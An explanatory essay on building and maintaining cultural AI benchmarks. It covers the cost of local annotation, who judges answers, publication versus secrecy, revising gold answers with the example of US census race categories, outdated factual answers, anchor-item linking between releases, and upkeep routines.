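Writing local questions can be cheap. The health study paid 10 rupees (about 11 US cents) per question and 20 rupees per rating, so writing the 810 new questions cost under $100, not including training and supervision. At the same rates, the questions for the larger Samiksha evaluation would cost about $2,700 and its 150,000 assessments about $34,000.

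Ratings cost more partly because people must rate every new model's answers. But 4,000 ratings, roughly the number that five of the models received for single answers, would cost about $900. Hamna and colleagues say that having people rate tens of thousands of answers would be too slow and expensive. The time and supervision required may support that claim, but raters' pay alone is a weak reason for a large company to rely entirely on model judges.

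What contributors receive also affects who takes part. Global PIQA offered co-authorship, which is valuable to a researcher but of little use to a farmer. The civil-society groups in Samiksha were not paid for their interviews, which favours groups with staff to spare. Hamna and colleagues plan to pay them in future.

None of these groups is a representative sample. The 15 people who wrote the health questions, including those about caring for older people, were aged 19 to 36, and 14 had studied beyond high school. *Global PIQA* describes its items as snapshots from its contributors, who may not represent whole cultures. IndQA's experts have more authority on literature or law than on what families usually eat or give as presents.

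Who should judge an answer depends on the subject. In the health study, raters found it hard to tell whether medical answers were correct, so Bhat and colleagues later asked whether they would trust the answers. But raters could trust a false answer that sounds confident. Doctors should check the facts, while patients can better judge whether the advice is clear and affordable.

*Inspect India Evals* (2026), from India's IT ministry, includes a cultural-knowledge test that a model judge scores with rubrics. A ministry can give a test official standing, but questions about caste, religion or regional politics would need independent reviewers.

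Publishing the questions makes it easier for local people to object to them, but developers may then train on them, deliberately or by accident. Global PIQA's organisers forbid training on its items or on synthetic data based on them, though violations would be hard to detect. Keeping questions secret makes leaks less likely but prevents outsiders from correcting mistakes. The audits of NormAd and the Icelandic tests were possible only because researchers could read the items. A developer that owns a test can see the answers even if its rivals can't. An independent organisation could hold most of the questions, publish a sample with its rubrics, and pay local reviewers to inspect the rest in confidence.

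## Revising a benchmark without losing comparability

Outdated answers in a benchmark need to be replaced, but every change makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. Government statisticians face the same problem whenever they change a census question, and benchmark makers can use some of their methods.

### How official categories change

US federal agencies classify people by race and ethnicity under a common standard, Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. Its main aim is to keep federal datasets comparable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026). The categories have changed more than once. In *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997), the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) split "Asian or Pacific Islander" in two.

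OMB revised the list again in 2024. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reports that many Hispanic, Middle Eastern and North African people had been choosing "some other race", so researchers couldn't tell who they were. The new standard combines the separate questions on race and Hispanic origin, adds a "Middle Eastern or North African" category and requires more detailed answers, according to the Census Bureau's *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (2024). The 1997 standard had counted people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as White.

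To compare figures from before and after such a change, statisticians build a bridge between the two lists by asking the same people both versions of the question and counting how the answers correspond. Suppose 100 people choose "Middle Eastern or North African" on the new form, and 70 of them choose "White" on the old form while 30 choose "some other race". If a later survey counts 10,000 people in the new category, an analyst can estimate that about 7,000 of them would have chosen "White" on the old form and about 3,000 "some other race".

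A bridge converts totals, not individuals. The 70–30 split may differ between states, and it may change over time because a new box on a form can alter how people describe themselves, as in Hacking's looping effect.

It's unclear whether the 2024 categories will come into general use. OMB (2024) gave agencies five years to comply, and in September 2025 it extended that deadline by six months. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) then reported that an official had confirmed the Trump administration was reviewing the categories and might not use them. In March 2026, OMB (2026) gave agencies another year to submit their plans. Two months later, the Census Bureau announced that its large annual survey would use the 1997 standards in 2027.

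In September, the administration proposed that the 2030 census stop asking about race (Wang, 2026, *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*). The proposal has not yet been adopted.

Civil-rights advocates told Talking Points Memo that the reversal looked political. A think tank founded by OMB's director had objected that finer categories support race-based policies. Official categories can therefore change, or change back, even if people still see one another the same way.

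### What a redrawn category does to a bias test

Imagine an American bias test with items sorted by the 1997 categories. Its "White" group has 80 items about people of European descent and 20 about Arab and Iranian Americans. A model's bias score is 0.02 on the first set and 0.30 on the second, so its score for the whole group is

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.076

If the test's makers adopt the 2024 list, the same answers give 0.02 for "White" and 0.30 for "Middle Eastern or North African". Anyone who compares the old and new "White" scores will think bias has fallen by about three-quarters. The old "White" score also hid the 0.30, which is the most serious result.

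Unlike census takers, benchmark makers can re-sort an item exactly if its text names the group. If they also kept each model's answers to individual items, they can recalculate old results under the new list of categories. Re-sorting won't help if the test never had any items about Arab Americans. The makers would have to write some, and they would have no earlier scores on those items for comparison.

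The annotators who produced the gold answers are harder to reclassify. A team that recruited annotators to match the 1997 categories may have had no Middle Eastern annotators, and its records wouldn't show this. If the team had instead recorded that an annotator was Lebanese American, later researchers could classify that person under any set of categories.

A benchmark also doesn't have to follow every official change. If the 2030 census stops asking about race, stereotypes about Arab Americans won't disappear, and a bias test should still cover them.

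### Four reasons to revise an answer

Test makers revise gold answers for four main reasons, and each calls for different treatment of the old scores.

| Reason | Example | What to do with the item | What to do with old scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | An Icelandic test has the bird instead of the country Turkey | Correct it | Recalculate them, or rerun the models if the question's text has changed |
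| Changed fact | Bihar banned alcohol in 2016 | Add a new answer and date both | Keep them, with their date |
| Changed meaning | "Gammon" became an insult | Ask people to label it again | Keep them, with their date, and check whether the new scores still measure the same thing |
| Redrawn category | "Middle Eastern or North African" | Re-sort the items and add missing groups | Recalculate them under both lists |

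Mixing up these reasons can leave wrong scores in the record. If a team treats Bihar's ban as an error and recalculates a score from 2015, it will mark a model wrong for an answer that was right at the time. If it treats a real error as a changed fact, the old scores stay wrong. When a correction also changes the questions, as NormAd's did, recalculating scores from saved answers isn't enough.

A test can also become less useful while all its answers are still right. Developers may have trained on leaked questions, or the test may be saturated, meaning all the leading models score near the top. Such a test needs new or harder questions of the same kind, but local people don't need to correct its answers. Because leaks raise scores and outdated answers lower the scores of up-to-date models, a test with both problems can look stable.

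### How many facts go out of date

Changed facts are the easiest of the four to count. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five popular tests of factual knowledge. They used a language model to pick out the questions whose answers can change, and an automated web search to look for the correct answers as of July 2025. One benchmark from 2023 still named China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it.

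The last column of this table multiplies the two before it:

| Benchmark | Released | Questions whose answers can change | Share of those that were outdated | Share of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 64% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 37% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28% | 3.2% |

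The eight models tested were marked wrong for giving the current answer on 8% to 24% of the questions whose answers can change. The effect on a total score is much smaller. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for this reason on 23% of those questions, which lowered its total score by about 4.5 percentage points. That is still enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores.

The figures are rough. The search returned wrong answers to about one in ten of 105 sampled questions, and such errors can make a correct benchmark answer look outdated. BoolQ's 64% is especially doubtful because its questions have yes-or-no answers. Random answers would disagree with the benchmark only about half the time, so the comparison of answers probably went wrong in many cases. On Natural Questions, the published figures imply that GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 99% of the outdated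 questions, which is hard to believe for a small model.

A test's age is also a poor guide to how outdated it is. Natural Questions is three years older than TruthfulQA but had a smaller share of outdated answers. Jiang and colleagues counted only questions with verifiable factual answers, which excludes opinions and most customs, so cultural benchmarks could age faster or slower than any of these tests.

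### Linking two releases

Replacing items can also change how hard a test is. If a model scores 75% on the old release and its successor scores 70% on the new one, the successor may be worse, or the new release may be harder. Linking separates these explanations with anchor items, which here are questions that appear unchanged in both releases. Linking uses the same item response model that Dhar and colleagues applied to Global MMLU.

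Suppose that the software sets zero on each scale at the average difficulty of that release's items. The two releases share 20 anchors, with a mean difficulty of 0.0 on the old scale and 0.4 on the new one. The anchors themselves haven't changed. They seem harder only because the other items in the new release are easier, so every position on the new scale is 0.4 too high. A model at 1.0 on the new scale therefore stands at

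1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6

on the old one. Its chance of answering an average anchor correctly is the same on both scales, since σ(1.0 − 0.4) and σ(0.6 − 0.0) are both 65%.

This works only if the anchors really haven't changed. Suppose one anchor is a question about whether wine is a suitable gift for a host in Bihar, and its gold answer is still the "yes" from before the alcohol ban. Models that take the ban into account answer "no" and lose the point, so the item seems 2.0 harder. With 20 anchors, their mean difficulty rises by 2.0/20 = 0.1, from 0.4 to 0.5, and the model is wrongly placed at 0.5 on the old scale instead of 0.6.

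Every model tested on the new release will look 0.1 weaker than it is. Their ranking doesn't change, but a real improvement of 0.1 since the old release would not show in the scores. A leaked anchor has the opposite effect. If it seems 2.0 easier, the mean falls to 0.3 and the model's position rises to 0.7.

Testers can screen anchors for this kind of drift:

1. Before looking at any scores, ask people from the society whether each anchor's gold answer is still right.
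2. Subtract each anchor's old difficulty from its new one. In the example, 19 anchors give about 0.4 and the Bihar question gives 2.4.
3. Find the median difference, which one extreme value hardly affects. Here it is 0.4.
4. Remove any anchor too far from the median for chance to explain. If each difference has a standard error of about 0.42, as in the Global MMLU example, the Bihar question's distance of 2.0 is nearly five times as much.
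5. Recalculate the shift from the remaining 19 anchors, and read the removed item to find out what changed.

The first step is the most important because the others assume that most anchors are stable. Suppose 12 of the 20 anchors are about religion, and they all become 1.0 harder as the society grows more secular. The median difference rises to 1.4, and the eight anchors that didn't change now look 1.0 too easy. A tester who relied on the statistics alone would remove those eight instead of the 12 that changed. Choosing anchors from many topics makes it less likely that most of them will shift together.

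Even with 20 good anchors, the shift has a standard error of about 0.42/√20 ≈ 0.09, so a difference of 0.1 between releases could easily be due to chance. A test meant to detect changes this small should have more anchors or more precise estimates of their difficulty.

### When the construct has changed

Linking corrects for differences in difficulty, but it is valid only if both releases measure the same ability. For example, the first release of an abuse-detection test might cover only attacks on social groups, while the second consists mostly of political insults. Model A might detect racism well but not recognise insults such as "gammon", while model B has the opposite strengths.

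| | Old release | New release | New release after subtracting 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Model B | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Neither model has changed, yet A seems to have got much worse and B much better. Adjusting both scores by a different number would not fix this, because A's score would have to go up and B's down. The anchors could pass every check for drift, since the problem is in the other items.

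A revised benchmark needs a new name and a new series of scores to avoid misleading readers. Its makers can run the same models on both versions for a while to show how the results differ.

Running the same models on both releases is also a good way to detect this problem, because a model whose files stay the same doesn't learn from taking the first test, as a person would. If the models' ranking changes a lot between releases, and by more than chance can explain, the releases probably measure different things. Companies withdraw older commercial models, so a benchmark's makers should keep a few open models for this purpose.

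### What benchmark makers do now

In practice, few developers update their benchmarks. Li and colleagues interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks on topics such as bias, toxicity and mental health. Only one regularly updated a benchmark, and he gave each dataset an expected expiry date. The other four hadn't updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

The developers knew that meanings change, but they lacked the time, money and incentive to update their benchmarks. One had intended to improve his benchmark but never found out whether anyone was using it. Another needed new data that was hard to get. Although the interviewers tried to keep the discussion to changes in meaning, the developers were more concerned about leaks and saturation, probably because they ran into these more often.

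Li and colleagues point out that AI research also has no agreed rules for when to revise or retire a benchmark. Software libraries, by contrast, have version numbers and notices that warn users when a release is being retired. The industry developers described internal safety tests that change constantly in response to user feedback, but companies rarely share these tests.

A sample of five people, mostly from the researchers' own networks, can help explain why makers don't update benchmarks, but it can't show how common the problem is. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 56 medical benchmarks, gives a better idea. It scored each benchmark on 46 criteria. A language model did the first pass, and three researchers corrected it. The review found no clear maintenance plan for 45 benchmarks (80%) and no public channel for feedback for 35 (63%), although the materials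 for 55 were public.

The reviewers looked only at public documents, so they could have missed unannounced maintenance. But a plan doesn't guarantee that anyone will carry it out. Cultural benchmarks are unlikely to be doing much better, because medical benchmarks should be easier to maintain than benchmarks about customs, since medicine has professional bodies that revise its guidelines.

### A routine for upkeep

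Two recent benchmarks from outside the study of culture have useful policies. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) introduces KNOWS, which tests whether AI agents can research a topic online and produce a document about it. KNOWS tasks can break when websites change. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) describes a test of programs that look for security flaws in code.

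For cultural tests, Bagheri Nezhad (2026), in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, proposes that makers report who wrote the items, which language varieties and groups they cover, and how local people checked them. He also recommends regular updates and new rounds of annotation. Together, these proposals suggest a routine that a small team could follow:

1. Date every gold answer. Record who wrote the item, whether it is a translation, and which people the answer describes. "Adults in Goa, surveyed in March 2026" is much more useful than "India".
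2. Freeze each release and give it a version number. RealVuln computes a digital fingerprint of its answers, code and prompts, so any change produces a new version, and every score names the version it belongs to. KNOWS also keeps its old versions available.
3. Survey people again about a random sample of items every year or two, along with the items most likely to change, such as those about laws. The makers of KNOWS have promised regular manual checks of 20 tasks and 23 web addresses that its scoring depends on.
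4. Give people a way to contest an answer. RealVuln publishes the reasoning behind each label and accepts challenges through its page on GitHub, a website for programmers. A cultural test would need a form in the local language that works on a phone.
5. Decide in advance when to retire an item or a whole release, and keep retired releases as a historical record.

A sample of 50 items is enough for a rough check. If none of the answers has changed, probably fewer than 6% of the answers in the whole test are outdated. If ten have changed, the share is probably between 10% and 34%, and the team should survey all the items again. As with KoBBQ, an item should fail twice before the team replaces its answer.

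Complaints about an answer should lead to a new survey, not an automatic change. People who object to an answer about caste or religion may be well organised but not typical. They may also be the only ones who know the answer is wrong, so the team should publish each complaint and what it decided.

Li and colleagues suggest shared rules for retiring benchmarks, based on saturation, changed meanings or a growing mismatch with what models encounter in use. A cultural benchmark could also retire questions when their last survey is too old. Each topic should have its own age limit, because five years would be too long for questions about payment apps and unnecessarily short for some funeral customs.

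### Which steps have evidence behind them

The trouble with NormAd's two releases showed that there is a strong case for freezing releases and saving answers. BanglaBBQ's results are decent evidence for having local people check items.

Repeated surveys have less direct support. The shifts in ChronoCulture's data are a good reason to repeat a survey, but they don't show how often to do it. Exam boards have used linking for decades, but with far more independent test-takers than a cultural benchmark has.

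Evidence for the remaining steps is thin. Bagheri Nezhad drew on more than 50 papers but did no new experiments. The KNOWS and RealVuln policies date from 2026, so it's too early to know whether their makers will keep to them. Gill and colleagues promise to replace broken tasks with ones of similar complexity but don't describe any way to link scores between versions. RealVuln's makers sell the scanner that ranks first on the benchmark's main measure, so it's especially important that outsiders can challenge the labels.

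### Who pays

The surveys can be cheap. Repeating a tenth of KoBBQ's survey might cost a few hundred dollars, plus someone's time to run it. Complex tasks take far more work to replace. Gill and colleagues estimate that each KNOWS task took 9 to 18 hours of expert work, so replacing 10 of the 110 tasks would take 90 to 180 hours.

Researchers usually get much more credit for publishing a new benchmark than for maintaining an old one. Chen and colleagues therefore want institutions to host benchmarks and commit long-term funding to them. Li and colleagues suggest that standards bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology collect information about who uses each test. Its makers could then at least judge whether their work is worth continuing.

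AI companies also benefit from good public tests and could easily afford to pay for them. To keep the companies from influencing the answers, their money could go into a common fund, and local reviewers could decide which items to change.

A permanent committee could manage the revisions. OMB set one up in 2024 to research racial and ethnic categories and review them regularly, because identities continue to change. Within two years, a new administration was reconsidering the categories for its own reasons. A benchmark that depends on one government for funding or categories could face the same problem.
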